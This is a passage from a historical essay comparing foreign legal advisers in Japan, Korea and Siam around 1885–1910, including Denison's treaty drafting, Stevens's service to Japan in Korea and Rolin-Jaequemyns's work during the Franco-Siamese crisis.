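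The telegram that Komura sent on 28 July follows this advice closely. The government printed it in English in *Correspondence Regarding the Negotiations Between Japan and Russia* (1904), presented to the Diet in March 1904. In the first part of the telegram, written for Kurino, Komura complains that Russia has tightened its hold on Manchuria and warns that Russian troops on Korea's border would be "a constant menace to the separate existence" of that country. The second part is a much gentler note verbale for Count Lamsdorff, the Russian foreign minister, which doesn't mention Manchuria, Korea or troops. In it, the Japanese government says only that it "would be glad" to examine with Russia the state of affairs in the Far East and to define each country's special interests there. Komura told Kurino to make clear that Japan's purposes were "entirely friendly".

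The first part was suitable for publication too. Komura objected that Russia's conduct threatened China's territory, equal trade for all nations and Korea's independence. Britain and the United States could sympathise with all three complaints.

Komura sent Kurino the actual terms on 3 August, with orders to hold them back until Russia agreed to talk. They too looked balanced, but the interests they recognised were unequal. Each side would respect the independence of China and Korea, recognise the other's interests, and send only as many troops as it needed and then withdraw them. Russia would have "special interests in railway enterprises" in Manchuria, while Japan would have "preponderating interests" in Korea and the exclusive right to give the Korean government advice and assistance, including military assistance.

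Lamsdorff said he was perfectly satisfied with the proposal to negotiate. Kurino gave him the terms on 12 August, and they went to Admiral Alexieff, the Tsar's viceroy in the Far East. Lamsdorff then asked to move the talks to Tokyo. Japan argued against the move in three telegrams and gave way on 9 September, when none of the terms had been settled. The correspondence would have made Japan look patient and Russia evasive to a foreign reader in 1904. That impression helped Japan because it had attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur about two days before it declared war on 10 February 1904.

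It is doubtful that Japan had decided on war by July 1903. Komura's answer, even as Denison reported it, shows only that the government was ready to fight if the talks failed. The University of Oregon's *About This Print* quotes the memoirs of Russia's finance minister at the time, apparently Sergei Witte, who thought that the Japanese proposal could have led to a peaceful settlement and blamed its failure on the endless discussion after it reached Alexieff. Recent Japanese research also stresses that an agreement was possible almost until the war began. So either Denison read too much into Komura's words or Shidehara exaggerated the story when he retold it. The mild wording suited both peace and war, since it left Russia free to accept and made Japan look reasonable if Russia refused.

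The best evidence on the question no longer exists. In May 1912, while helping Denison clear out his office drawers, Shidehara found 14 or 15 successive drafts of one telegram to Kurino, all in Denison's handwriting, and asked to keep them as models. Denison thought for a moment and threw them on the fire. He explained that the success belonged to Komura, and that anyone who read the drafts might think Denison had directed the negotiations from behind the scenes. This modesty deeply moved Shidehara, but burning the drafts also made it impossible to tell which phrases were Denison's, what Komura had changed, and whether a line about avoiding war had appeared in an early version.

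### "Guidance, protection and control"

In the telegram of July 1903, Komura called Korea's independence "absolutely essential" to Japan's safety. Two weeks after declaring war, Japan obtained a protocol that let its troops move freely in Korea, and a later agreement put an adviser chosen by Japan in the Korean foreign ministry.

Japan and Russia made peace at Portsmouth, New Hampshire, in September 1905, with President Theodore Roosevelt as mediator. Komura and Takahira Kogorō, the Japanese minister in Washington, signed for Japan. Denison came with them and prepared the final text with the Russian jurist Fyodor Martens, according to *People, Part Two* on the Portsmouth Peace Treaty website. In Article 2, Russia accepted that Japan had paramount interests in Korea and promised not to interfere with any measures of "guidance, protection and control" that Japan might find necessary there.

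Shidehara later explained that the clause was so abstract because the government already foresaw that it might annex Korea but thought it improper to say so in the treaty. It therefore needed words that would allow annexation without naming it. Shidehara also said, according to Hattori, that Denison had taught him to use this kind of language. Denison told him that guidance normally turned into protection sooner or later, which then gave a reason to move on to control.

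The order of the three words therefore mattered to Denison. Shidehara wanted to use the same phrase in the renewed alliance with Britain, signed in August 1905, but someone transposed two words during editing, so the text read "guidance, control and protection". Nobody noticed until after the signing, and Denison was very sorry. The slip probably made no legal difference, since Britain had allowed Japan all three, but it spoiled the sequence Denison had described, in which each of the three prepared the way for the next.

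Events in Korea followed the sequence Denison had predicted. In 1903 Japan had asked for the right to give "advice and assistance". It made Korea a protectorate in late 1905, tightened its hold with a further agreement in 1907, and annexed the country in August 1910. Shidehara, who watched from the ministry, thought the prediction was coming true "step by step".

The remark may have been a forecast, a warning or drafting advice. Shidehara recalled no hint of disapproval from Denison, but he might not have recorded any, because he himself regarded the annexation as natural and received a set of gold cups for his part in it. Denison's opinion is harder to know than his actions, but he understood what the words would lead to, helped to put them into a treaty and minded when an editor got them in the wrong order.

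### Whom Denison served

Denison's job had hardly changed since the 1880s. He found out what the minister wanted and looked for the English words most likely to get it. Under Ōkuma and Mutsu, that meant helping Japan recover powers that foreign governments had taken from it. Under Komura, from 1904, it also meant helping Japan take such powers from Korea. His skills served both purposes equally well. He knew how an abstract clause could become a concrete privilege because he had spent twenty years trying to undo such clauses.

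Boissonade told his employers in 1887 that no independent state should appoint foreign judges, a principle that would have protected Korea as much as Japan. Shidehara records no comparable objection from Denison. The only restraint Denison is reported to have urged was the sentence about avoiding war, which he dropped after one reply from Komura. But the British and American governments also accepted Japan's control of Korea in 1905, so few Western diplomats would have supported a protest from him. The Japanese government could rely on him completely, and for that reason the Koreans could not expect his knowledge of unequal treaties to protect them.

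His employers were loyal to him in return. After Japan defeated China in 1895, Russia, Germany and France forced it to give back the Liaodong peninsula, and hardliners in the army and navy blamed Denison for failing to foresee this. Mutsu and the prime minister, Itō Hirobumi, defended him. In 1896 the Emperor gave him a high decoration and 10,000 yen. In 1902 Denison became the first foreigner to receive the Grand Cordon of the Order of the Rising Sun, awarded along with 15,000 yen for his work on the British alliance. These were large sums, but he received them after doing the work, and he had already stayed for well over a decade without them.

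In July 1912 Denison secretly made a will. He left the gold cups the Emperor had given him to Ishii Kikujirō, a senior diplomat, and his library to Shidehara, who kept it until an American air raid burned his house down in 1945. Denison died in Tokyo on 3 July 1914. He received a state funeral and the Order of the Chrysanthemum, Japan's highest honour. His grave is beside Komura's in the Aoyama cemetery, outside the section for foreigners.

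The ministry replaced Denison even though its own diplomats had learned to draft in English and Japan had by then regained jurisdiction over foreigners and control of its tariffs. Shidehara, then at the embassy in London, looked for another foreign lawyer, and the ministry hired Thomas Baty, an English specialist in international law. Like Denison, Baty stayed in Japan for the rest of his life.

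## Owen Denny and Durham Stevens in Korea: advisers chosen by another power

Korea also hired Western advisers on law and diplomacy, but foreign governments usually had a say in the choice. In a 1980 study, translated into Japanese by 岩谷 (Iwatani) and a colleague, the Korean historian Hong Soon-ho lists six men who held such posts before Japan annexed Korea in 1910, along with the person who recommended each of them.

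| Adviser | Nationality | In post | Recommended by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Georg von Möllendorff | German | 1882–1885 | Li Hongzhang, Chinese statesman |
| Owen Denny | American | 1886–1890 | Li Hongzhang |
| Charles LeGendre | American | 1890–1899 | American minister in Seoul |
| Clarence Greathouse | American | 1890–1899 | Japanese minister in Seoul |
| Laurent Crémazy | French | 1900–1905 | French minister in Seoul |
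| Durham Stevens | American | 1904–1908 | Japanese minister in Seoul |

Hong thinks the appointments followed the balance of power in Seoul. Li chose the advisers until China and Japan went to war in 1894. After that, Japan, Russia and the Western legations competed to fill the posts, because a countryman at court helped a legation win concessions. Even Crémazy, a former pupil of Boissonade who saw himself as Boissonade's successor, got his post through French diplomats.

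Denny and Stevens were both Americans whom a powerful neighbour had put forward to advise Korea. Denny publicly attacked China's claims over Korea two years after Li recommended him. Stevens worked for Japan until two Koreans attacked him in San Francisco.

### Denny's case against China

After Möllendorff tried to bring in Russia as Korea's protector, Li had him recalled in 1885 and persuaded Denny, a former American consul-general in Shanghai, to become adviser to the Korean king. According to *In the Service of His Korean Majesty*, a history of Korea's customs service in the 1880s, Denny was supposed to give pro-Chinese advice. China was also sending an official called a "resident" to Seoul and interfering more in Korean affairs.

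Korean kings had paid tribute to China for centuries, and Western governments were unsure whether this made Korea a dependent state. The American diplomat William Rockhill recalled in *China's Intercourse with Korea from the XVth Century to 1895* (1905) that they heard Korea was China's vassal, but also that it was "entirely independent as far as her government, religion, and intercourse with foreign states" went. John Russell Young, another American diplomat, wrote in an 1883 dispatch quoted by Hara (1998) that China had only a "sentimental, ceremonial suzerainty". Suzerainty is a stronger state's partial authority over a weaker one, and Young thought that in Korea it was limited to gifts and courtesies.

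By then Chinese officials were defining the relationship more strictly. The trade rules that China drew up with Korea in 1882, which the U.S. State Department printed in translation, described their terms as concessions by China "to her tributary state", so the terms fell outside the most-favoured-nation clauses in China's treaties. Kim Hyung-jong's *The Transformation of Korea-China Relations in the 19th Century* describes a general effort by China to turn the old bond between superior and tributary into the modern one between suzerain and vassal.

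In his 1888 pamphlet *China and Korea*, Denny accepted that Korea paid tribute to China but answered that this did not make it a vassal. He argued that a tributary state kept its independence, so Korea was China's equal in law and China had no right to interfere in its government or diplomacy. According to *Comments on the Study of Denny's China and Korea in Japanese Academia* (Zhang and Guo, 2022), he was the first to analyse the relationship between the two countries in terms of international law.

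The distinction between paying tribute and lacking sovereignty had respectable support in Wheaton's textbook, which Denison had explained to Japanese officials a few years earlier. *Suzerainty, International Law, and Translation* reproduces two of Wheaton's examples. The main naval powers of Europe had once paid tribute to the Barbary states of North Africa, and nobody thought this made them any less sovereign. Wallachia and Moldavia, in today's Romania, paid tribute to the Ottoman Empire and had little more than "a shadow of sovereignty". For Wheaton, then, a country's sovereignty depended on who actually governed it and conducted its foreign relations, not on tribute alone.

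Korea had a good claim on that test. The king governed through his own ministers, his 1876 treaty with Japan had called Korea an independent state, and he had signed a treaty with the United States in 1882. But the 1882 trade rules weaken Denny's argument, because Korea had accepted a text that treated it as less than a foreign country. The University of Oregon's catalogue entry for the pamphlet calls the argument unconvincing. The argument was probably stronger for the past than for 1888. China had seldom interfered in Korea before the 1880s, but by 1888 it was doing so, and a lawyer on the Chinese side could have used Wheaton's test to argue that Korea was becoming more like Wallachia.

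The question had just arisen in practice, when the king appointed envoys to the United States and Europe in 1887 and China obstructed them. In the dispatch *Mr. Bayard to Mr. Dinsmore*, Thomas Bayard, the American secretary of state, wrote that this justified an expression of "surprise and regret" through the American legation in Peking. Li then prescribed formalities for the new minister to observe in the United States. The minister, Pak Chung Yang, reached Washington on 9 January 1888 and wrote directly to Bayard the next day to arrange to present his credentials. Bayard replied the same day, so the United States was dealing with Korea as a state that could represent itself.

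Neither the pamphlet nor the American reply got the Chinese resident out of Seoul. Denny left his post in February 1890, and China gave up its claim over Korea only in 1895, after losing a war to Japan. The pamphlet was more successful in Japan, whose government had its own reasons for wanting China out of Korea. Zhang and Guo describe a short "Denny fever" there, which faded once the war had begun and Japan went on to take Korea.

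### The agreement of August 1904

Japan's method was more thorough than Li's. Its army was already in Korea, fighting Russia, when Hayashi Gonsuke, the Japanese minister in Seoul, and Yun Chi Ho, Korea's acting foreign minister, signed a three-article agreement on 22 August 1904.

Under Article I, Korea had to hire a Japanese subject, recommended by Japan, as financial adviser and take his counsel on "all matters concerning finance". Japan chose Megata, who had a Harvard degree.

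Article II required Korea to engage "a foreigner recommended by the Japanese Government" at its foreign ministry and to take his counsel before dealing with any important foreign matter. The text in "The World and Japan" Database did not oblige Korea to follow his advice, so on paper he had no more power than Rolin-Jaequemyns had in Siam. But the agreement gave Korea no way to refuse Japan's candidate and set no term for his service, and Korea could not act on important foreign matters before he knew what it intended.

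Article III removed most of the freedom that Article II had left. It required Korea to consult the Japanese government itself before making treaties or conducting other important diplomatic business, including granting concessions to foreigners or signing contracts with them.

If the Korean foreign minister wanted to ask the United States for help against Japan, Article II required him to show the plan to an adviser Japan had picked, and Article III required him to consult Tokyo as well. Japan would learn of the appeal before Washington did, and could press the emperor, as the Korean king had been titled since 1897, to drop it.

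Komura, the Japanese foreign minister, gave a copy of the agreement to Lloyd Griscom, the American minister in Tokyo. In *Mr. Griscom to Mr. Hay*, Griscom reported that Komura said Article III would not affect Korea's existing treaties or foreigners' concessions, or interfere with foreigners' legitimate business in future. This assurance gave the treaty powers little reason to object on their own account. Griscom also reported that Japan had chosen Stevens, and thought it "superfluous" to tell the State Department anything about him.

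### Stevens in Seoul

Stevens was well known in Washington because he had worked for Japan's legation there for many years. In 1888 he helped it negotiate the equal treaty with Mexico. According to Wikipedia's *Durham Stevens*, he defended Japan's Korean policy during the war with China, arguing that Chinese conservatism was holding Korea back and that more Japanese power would bring reform. He went to Hawaii in 1901 and 1902 to represent Japanese interests. The Japanese emperor had just decorated him for the fourth time when he was about to become adviser to Korea's government, according to a New York Times report of October 1904 reprinted in *Durham White Stevens* (2015).

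Stevens remained an employee of the Japanese Foreign Ministry, assigned to its Washington legation, while he advised the Korean foreign ministry, according to a 2013 article in the Korean history journal *Sachong*. He asked Horace Allen, the American representative in Seoul, to keep his contract from becoming public. Japanese newspapers welcomed the arrangement, though some journals worried about what Japan could do if Stevens disagreed with it. British, American and Russian observers assumed that he would have to follow Japanese orders.

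When Stevens learned that Emperor Kojong meant to send foreign powers a message denouncing Japan's domination, he discussed it with Hayashi and then threatened the emperor at an audience. After the Japanese legation in Washington told him of a secret message to Charles Needham, an American university president who advised the Korean legation there, Stevens went back to protest. He told the emperor to take his advice before conducting foreign affairs, as the contract required. In this case, the duty to consult an adviser served to stop Korea from using any other adviser.

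The *Sachong* article also argues that because Stevens controlled Korean diplomacy, Korea could not properly learn of, or protest against, Japan's seizure in February 1905 of Dokdo, a group of islets that Japan calls Takeshima. This conclusion needs more caution than the account of the audiences, because the two countries still dispute the islets and the article sets out to answer a Japanese argument about them. But it is hard to see how a protest could have gone through a foreign ministry where Stevens had to see all important business.

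In November 1905 Japan made Korea a protectorate and took over its foreign relations. *Japanning of Korea*, a New Zealand newspaper page on Papers Past, lists the terms of a 1907 convention. Korea had to appoint any Japanese whom Japan's resident-general recommended, and could not appoint other foreigners without consulting him, so Japan no longer needed a special clause for one adviser.

### San Francisco, 1908

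Stevens travelled to the United States in March 1908 and defended Japanese rule to reporters in San Francisco. According to Bunk's *'I Decided To Kill Him And Kill Myself'*, he argued that Japan was bringing progress to a backward and corrupt country, that most Koreans welcomed it, and that some other power would have stepped in if Japan had not. He denied that Japan was exploiting Korea for profit. He did not mention that Japanese troops were then fighting Korean resistance forces and executing captives.

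The last of his three arguments was the most serious, since Russia and China had both tried to dominate Korea. But it explains at most why Japan wanted control, and the fighting makes it hard to believe that most Koreans welcomed Japanese control. Stevens also expected Japan to annex Korea. The *Durham Stevens* article reports that when he and a Japanese official discussed how long this would take, the official guessed three years and Stevens five.

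On 22 March four Koreans went to Stevens's hotel to demand an apology. The next day two others, Jeon Myeong-un and Jang In-hwan, attacked him outside the Ferry Building, and he died of his wounds two days later. The New Zealand Herald's *Indignant Coreans* (1908), a cable printed that week, still called him "diplomatic adviser to the Corean Government" and gave his remark that Japanese rule was a blessing as the reason for the attack. The two men did not apologise. They called Stevens a "traitor to Korea" and blamed his plans for thousands of deaths. He probably never thought he owed Korea the loyalty they expected.

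### Why the sponsor kept one man and lost the other

A foreign government chose each adviser, so selection alone cannot explain why they behaved so differently. Their working conditions after appointment were much less alike.

| | Denny | Stevens |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by | Li Hongzhang | Japanese government |
| Formal employer, and so paymaster | Korea | Korea, while he kept his Japanese post |
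| Instructions | Korean court, with no regular line to Li | Komura and Hayashi |
| Who could remove him | Korea, though China could press for it | In practice, Japan |
| Future | Home in the United States | Japanese Foreign Ministry |

Korea formally employed both men, so wages probably explain less of the difference in their conduct than Stevens's career with Japan does. Stevens could return to the Japanese ministry that had employed and decorated him for years, and he would have lost that career if he had defended Korea against Japan. Li had no post to keep open for Denny and no promotion to offer him.

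Removal also worked differently for the two men. Li had got rid of Möllendorff, yet Denny stayed for about two years after publishing his pamphlet. When Denny left, the king did not have to accept another of Li's candidates, and according to Hong's list, the American minister recommended the next adviser. If Korea had dismissed Stevens, Article II would have obliged it to engage whomever Japan recommended next.

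A simpler explanation is that Japan knew whom it was choosing. Stevens had argued Japan's case in Korea ten years before he got the job and may have sincerely believed it. Li relied on Denny, a foreign acquaintance whose own government treated Korea as independent. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of conviction and career, and for Stevens both would have favoured Japan. But Möllendorff also turned away from Li, which suggests that Li's difficulty was more than one bad choice.

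Denny was a hired adviser, even though an outsider had proposed him, because the Korean court could listen to him, ignore him or replace him. Stevens was an imposed adviser, because Korea paid him but had no control over him.

### Korea's other advocates

Denny's arguments did not free Korea from China, but he was arguing only against China. The years from 1904 to 1907 are a better test of whether able advocates can keep a weak state independent, because Korea then had several and used them.

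Hong describes the Korean government as passive because it left questions of international law to foreigners. Sino-NK's *Navigating Powers* (2026), a review of a book by the historian Sheila Miyoshi Jager, reports the opposite view, that the court played rival empires against each other to protect its autonomy. The record after 1904 supports Jager more than Hong. Kim Ki-Seok's *Emperor Gwangmu's Diplomatic Struggles to Protect His Sovereignty before and after 1905* describes the emperor's diplomatic efforts. Kim is defending the emperor against the American historian Tyler Dennett, who blamed him for betraying his own country, but much of Kim's evidence comes from American and British diplomatic files.

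In January 1904, before the war between Japan and Russia, the emperor declared Korea neutral. A French teacher and a Belgian adviser drafted the declaration, and the French consul at Chefoo in China helped to get it to the powers. Britain, Germany, France and Italy sent supportive replies within days. Japan ignored the declaration and landed two divisions. The declaration was competently drafted, but none of the four governments was prepared to stop Japanese troops. Stevens had not yet arrived, so the failure cannot be blamed on him.

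The emperor relied most on the United States. Under Article I of the two countries' 1882 treaty, printed in the Directory and Chronicle, if another power treated either country unjustly, the other would, once told of the case, use its "good offices" to help arrange a friendly settlement. The clause promised this effort but no military help, and historians disagree about whether it created a real obligation.

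Korea had trouble even reporting it. Korea was not represented when Russia and Japan met at Portsmouth in 1905, and Washington turned away a young emissary, Syngman Rhee, saying he had no authority to represent the emperor. That autumn, while Japan was watching the legations in Seoul, the emperor gave a letter invoking the clause to Homer Hulbert, an American teacher he trusted. Hulbert sent it in the American diplomatic pouch for safety and travelled separately. The American minister told the State Department about the mission in advance, and Hulbert later said it had been "a mistake" to ask for the minister's help. Japan forced the protectorate treaty on Korea just before Hulbert reached Washington, and the American government declined to act.

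A better messenger would probably not have changed the answer. In July 1905 William Taft, the American secretary of war, and the Japanese prime minister, Katsura, had recorded their views in a secret memorandum. Kim reads it as a bargain that gave Japan a free hand in Korea and the United States one in the Philippines. Roosevelt confirmed every word of it by telegram. In January 1905 he had already written that the United States could not interfere for the Koreans against Japan, because "They could not strike one blow in their own defense." He objected to Korea's weakness, which a lawyer could not have argued away.

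Stevens's presence does make Korea an imperfect test. After 1904 its official adviser was working for Japan, and people like Hulbert and Needham had to go around him in secret. With a loyal adviser at the foreign ministry, Korea might have sent its appeals earlier and in better order, but it would still have faced Japanese troops in Seoul and an American president who had made up his mind.

In June 1906 the emperor wrote to the heads of nine treaty powers to declare the protectorate treaty void, and entrusted the letters to Hulbert. Kim finds virtually no legal defect in the emperor's papers. Hulbert kept the letters for many years. They later passed to the chairman of the Korean Affairs Institute in America, and were found only in 1993, among papers his widow had given to Columbia University. In 1907 the emperor sent envoys to the peace conference at The Hague, and Japan used the mission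 to justify forcing him to abdicate.

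## Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns in Siam, 1892–1902

Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, Siam's first General Adviser, was better known among international lawyers than any adviser Japan or Korea employed. He had founded the leading society of international lawyers and had been Belgium's interior minister. He reached Bangkok in September 1892 and left in 1901, a few months before he died. In his first year, France took the Siamese lands east of the Mekong. Much of his later work aimed to prevent a second crisis and to give Siam courts that foreigners might accept.

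### A lost fortune

Rolin-Jaequemyns came from a family of lawyers and politicians in Ghent. According to Walraet's entry in a Belgian colonial biography, *Rolin-Jaequemyns* (1948), his wife's money let him spend his time on history, politics and law instead of looking for clients. In the late 1860s he started a law review with two friends, the Dutch jurist Tobias Asser and the English jurist John Westlake. In September 1873 he gathered a group of jurists in Ghent's town hall, where they founded the Institute of International Law.

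Rolin-Jaequemyns was interior minister from 1878 to 1884 and lost his seat in parliament in 1886. According to Salmon's *Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns*, he and his wife then gave up most of their fortune to save a close relative from bankruptcy, and at 57 he needed a paid job.

He looked for one in Egypt, where he joined the bar of the mixed courts that Japan had considered copying a few years earlier. Prince Damrong, one of King Chulalongkorn's chief ministers, met him there in the winter of 1891. The king had asked Damrong to bring back an adviser of integrity and ability, and Damrong had found no one suitable in Europe. Rolin-Jaequemyns also had the advantage of coming from a neutral country with no colonies near Siam. De Saint-Hubert's *Rolin-Jaequemyns (Chao Phya Aphay Raja) and the Belgian Legal Advisors in Siam* recounts that Chulalongkorn had to persuade Egypt's ruler to release him, arguing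 that Egypt was closer to Europe and could replace him more easily.

In January 1895 Rolin-Jaequemyns wrote to a colleague about his new post, saying that he could not give an order even to a policeman and that his authority came entirely from the weight the Siamese gave to his opinions. But ministers made their proposals to the king through him, so the important business of every department passed through his hands. He probably saw more of the government's work than most ministers did, and he would have lost that position as soon as the king stopped trusting him.

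### The left bank of the Mekong

France already controlled Vietnam and Cambodia, and it wanted the left, or eastern, bank of the Mekong, in today's Laos. Many supporters of French expansion believed the river would become a trade route into southern China. French officials had looked for old documents showing that the emperors of Vietnam had once ruled the Lao kingdoms, which would have given France, as Vietnam's protector, a claim to the land. Siam had the advantage of already holding posts on the left bank.

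De Saint-Hubert says that Rolin-Jaequemyns based his dealings with foreign powers on two principles from his earlier career: that small states had the same legal rights as large ones, and that states should settle their disputes by arbitration. But in articles of the 1870s and 1880s, which Salmon quotes, he also argued that the great powers of Europe could lawfully intervene together in the Ottoman Empire for peace and humanity. He added that they had a duty to use this authority when peace clearly required it, and to keep within just limits. On that view, the other powers should have cared about what France did to Siam, but Siam could not make them act.

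Britain was the only power likely to help, because it had most of Siam's foreign trade. *The Anglo-French Declaration of January 1896 and the Independence of Siam* (Jeshurun, 1970) describes two Siamese requests made soon after the adviser's arrival. In November 1892 Siam's legation in London asked for what the Foreign Office called a "protectorate of a modified kind". In December it proposed a treaty under which Siam would cede no land without British approval and Britain would protect Siam from annexation. Lord Rosebery, the foreign secretary, rejected both. He then told the French that he would not interfere in any settlement they made with Siam.

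On 12 March 1893 Auguste Pavie, the French minister in Bangkok, formally asked the king to give up the left bank, and the king refused. In April French forces occupied Siamese posts there, and Siamese troops tried to retake them. Du Corail and Smithies (2011), in *The French army and Siam, 1893–1914*, judge that Rolin-Jaequemyns advised the king badly and that Henry Jones, the British minister, was imprudent to support the refusal. In their view France no longer needed its old documents by then, because Siamese resistance gave it a better pretext.

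The criticism is partly fair. In April the British Foreign Office told the Siamese legation that Siam was too weak to stop France and should give way "and save the rest". In May it urged the Siamese to settle quickly. Jones, however, was writing to London about France's "unjust and brutal aggression on a peaceful neighbor" (quoted in *The Struggle for the Mekong Banks 1892–1896*, 1968). The Siamese court could see Jones's sympathy at first hand, and may have hoped London would come round to his view. A good legal case could achieve little without a court to hear it or an ally to enforce it, and Britain had already refused to be that ally. But giving way in March might not have satisfied France. By May Rosebery himself feared the French would ask for too much.

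### Paknam and the ultimatum

On 13 July 1893, or 14 July by Jeshurun's dating, two French gunboats exchanged fire with the Siamese defences at Paknam, near the mouth of the Chao Phraya river, and sailed on to Bangkok. *France and Siam*, a telegram in New Zealand's Bruce Herald, reported 20 Siamese and three French dead. The French government explained that its orders not to enter the river had arrived too late, and the Paris newspapers were delighted by the delay.

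On 15 July the Siamese minister in London asked about naval support. Rosebery told Jones to "dispel any idea" that Britain would help to defend Bangkok, and the Foreign Office complained to the minister that his government had ignored British advice. On 20 July the French presented an ultimatum giving Siam 24 hours to accept their demands, which included the left bank, or face a blockade of its coast.

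The Siamese tried to change the territorial terms. Pavie reported that they would have accepted everything without objection if not for Jones and Rolin-Jaequemyns. France started the blockade and made more demands. According to the Evening Post's *France and Siam*, France now also wanted Siamese forces out of the port of Chantabun, south-east of Bangkok, and no Siamese warships on the Mekong. On that evidence, the attempt to bargain probably left Siam worse off.

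Britain did intervene at the end of July. A French diplomat in London had offered to give up France's claim to the upper Mekong, near British Burma, if Britain would let France annex the Siamese provinces of Siem Reap and Battambang. The annexation would have brought France close to Bangkok, and Jeshurun finds that Rosebery and his ambassador in Paris used the threat of war to prevent it. Rosebery was worried about British trade and strategy, and not much about Siam's legal title to the provinces, which France had recognised in 1867.

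In the treaty of 3 October 1893 Siam gave up the left bank of the Mekong. French troops occupied the district around Chantabun until 1905. Focus on Belgium's *Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, the most influential European in Thailand* credits him with negotiating the settlement, but de Saint-Hubert records that the French negotiator refused to let him take part, apparently because the French took him seriously.

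A convention signed with the treaty also let France challenge the verdicts of Siamese courts in certain cases. Siamese judges in Bangkok tried an official, Phra Yot, over the death of a French officer in Kham Muon, on the left bank, and acquitted him on 17 March 1894. *The Case of Kieng Chek Kham Muon before the Franco-Siamese Mixed Court*, the printed record, notes that the French minister announced three days later that France would take the judgment to a mixed court. That court convicted Phra Yot in June. French judges thus helped convict a Siamese official for acts on land that Siam had held at the time, the kind of power Boissonade had warned Japan against in 1887.

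### A guarantee made without Siam

In 1895 Chulalongkorn wrote to his interior minister that Siam could protect itself by negotiating settlements, keeping enough strength to maintain peace, and reforming its administration. Rolin-Jaequemyns worked on all three. He had already asked Henri Brialmont, the general who had designed Belgium's defences, to plan three forts on the river above Paknam, and Siam received the plans in 1895. The British thought such spending pointless. In November 1894 the foreign secretary, Lord Kimberley, had told Prince Svasti, a Siamese envoy, that Siam could never hope to resist the French.

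Diplomacy was more promising. In late 1894 the Siamese legation in London repeatedly suggested that Siam would not want Britain to control it as it controlled Egypt, but would not mind becoming another Belgium. The great powers had jointly guaranteed Belgium's independence and neutrality in the 1830s. The suggestion may have come from the General Adviser, who had lived in both Egypt and Belgium, though Jeshurun attributes it only to the legation.

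The British had been considering something similar. Rosebery had wanted a joint guarantee of Siam since August 1893, because he did not want a French army on the border of British Burma or French tariffs on British trade. Rolin-Jaequemyns spent several months of 1895 in Europe, where he met Lord Salisbury, the new British prime minister, and Gabriel Hanotaux, the French foreign minister, as well as politicians and jurists he already knew.

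In August 1895 Salisbury proposed a joint guarantee of Siam to the French ambassador. By October he was offering only an agreement that neither country would advance into the Chao Phraya valley. The two governments signed a declaration to that effect in January 1896, and also promised not to help any third power intervene there. The valley contained Bangkok and about four-fifths of Siam's population, but the declaration did not cover the eastern provinces that France wanted or the Malay Peninsula, where some British ministers wanted land. Salisbury privately admitted that the Siamese might conclude that Britain had abandoned everything outside the valley to the French.

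He published a dispatch with the declaration, denying this and stating that Britain recognised Siam's rights in all its territory. The Siamese legation soon tested his assurance by advertising in English newspapers for Englishmen to serve as Siamese commissioners near the French border. The Foreign Office refused to let British subjects take the jobs. One official asked what Britain would say to a French commissioner in the Malay states. Rosebery, by then out of office, wrote that he could not make head or tail of the declaration, and that "neither seems left to Siam".

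De Saint-Hubert says Rolin-Jaequemyns helped to pave the way for the declaration. He probably encouraged Salisbury to act, but in Jeshurun's account he played a small part. Britain had wanted a guarantee for two years before his visit, the two powers settled the terms without consulting Siam, and Siam's envoys got much less than they wanted. Even so, Jeshurun thinks the declaration did more to preserve Siam's independence than the better-known Anglo-French agreement of 1904, which largely repeated it.

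### The secret convention of 1897

Less than ten days after signing the declaration, Salisbury opened talks with Siam about the Malay Peninsula. Britain feared that another power might obtain a harbour there or build a canal across the narrow strip of land further north. In a secret convention of April 1897, Chulalongkorn promised not to cede any territory south of Bang Tapan, a town on the peninsula, to another country, and Britain promised to help him resist any country that tried to take it. Article III also barred him from granting foreigners any "special privilege or advantage" in land or trade there without Britain's written consent.

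Siam thus obtained the British promise of defence it had sought in 1892, but only for the region that Britain wanted to keep for itself. The agreement also conflicted with Siam's other treaties, which entitled foreigners to trade there and usually included a most-favoured-nation clause.

Prince Devawongse, the Siamese foreign minister, noticed the difficulty before he signed. According to Numnonda, he asked the British to assure him that Article III would not affect rights other treaty powers already had. The British consul, W. J. Archer, replied that Britain had to keep the words "special privilege or advantage" and could not distinguish between large and small concessions. Devawongse had not asked about either point, and had himself proposed the wording Archer was defending. Both governments wanted to finish before the king left for Europe, so there was no time for another letter. About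 twenty years later, when the next king was planning a trip abroad, Siamese officials recalled how Britain had made Siam sign just before the earlier trip.

The convention was difficult to apply. If a German company asked to lease land for a mine in Kelantan, one of the Malay states under Siam, Siam would have to ask Britain. If Britain objected, Siamese officials would have to refuse the company without giving the real reason, even if Germany's treaty seemed to allow the lease. Officials had to invent reasons for delay, and other powers could accuse them of breaking treaties. Britain did not even officially inform Sir Frank Swettenham, its chief adviser on Malay affairs, about the convention, although it relied on his advice. A Colonial Office official called this arrangement "ludicrous and intolerable".

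In 1902 Britain suggested publishing the convention, and Siam objected strongly. Siam had just refused to give France similar rights in the east, arguing that they would break the most-favoured-nation clause. If the convention became public, France would learn that Siam had already given Britain more than it had refused France. The convention bound Siam until 1909.

### Arbitration with America, but not with France

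While Rolin-Jaequemyns was in Bangkok, Siam submitted several disputes with Britain and the United States to arbitration. One concerned Marion Cheek, an American who ran a teak business in northern Siam. According to Singh's *Of International Law, Semi-colonial Thailand, and Imperial Ghosts* (2018), Cheek ran out of capital in 1888. The Siamese government lent him money twice, partly because it wanted competition for the British firms that dominated the trade. Between 1890 and 1892 he repeatedly failed to pay the interest, and the government seized the business.

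The United States took up the claim. In July 1897 Devawongse and the American minister, John Barrett, agreed to submit the whole dispute to Sir Nicholas Hannen, the chief justice of Britain's Supreme Court for China and Japan, in Shanghai.

Siam argued that the loan agreements required Cheek to pay interest every 31 March, and that his failure to do so entitled it to take the property. Hannen decided that the contracts neither contained such a condition nor necessarily implied it. Without that condition, Siam had no right to seize the business, and the seizure violated Siam's 1856 treaty with the United States. In March 1898 Hannen awarded Cheek's estate 706,721 ticals, the Siamese currency.

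Singh sees the case as evidence that private law, like international law, worked against countries such as Siam. Hannen was part of the treaty system, since his court existed to try British subjects under consular jurisdiction, but the award depended on a gap in contracts that Siamese officials had made before Rolin-Jaequemyns arrived. A judge with no connection to that system might have found the same gap. The concessions then attracted a French diplomat, who wanted a French syndicate to buy them and hoped to register some 20,000 migrant workers in the northern forests as French protégés. The plan failed because a French bank took too long to commit the money.

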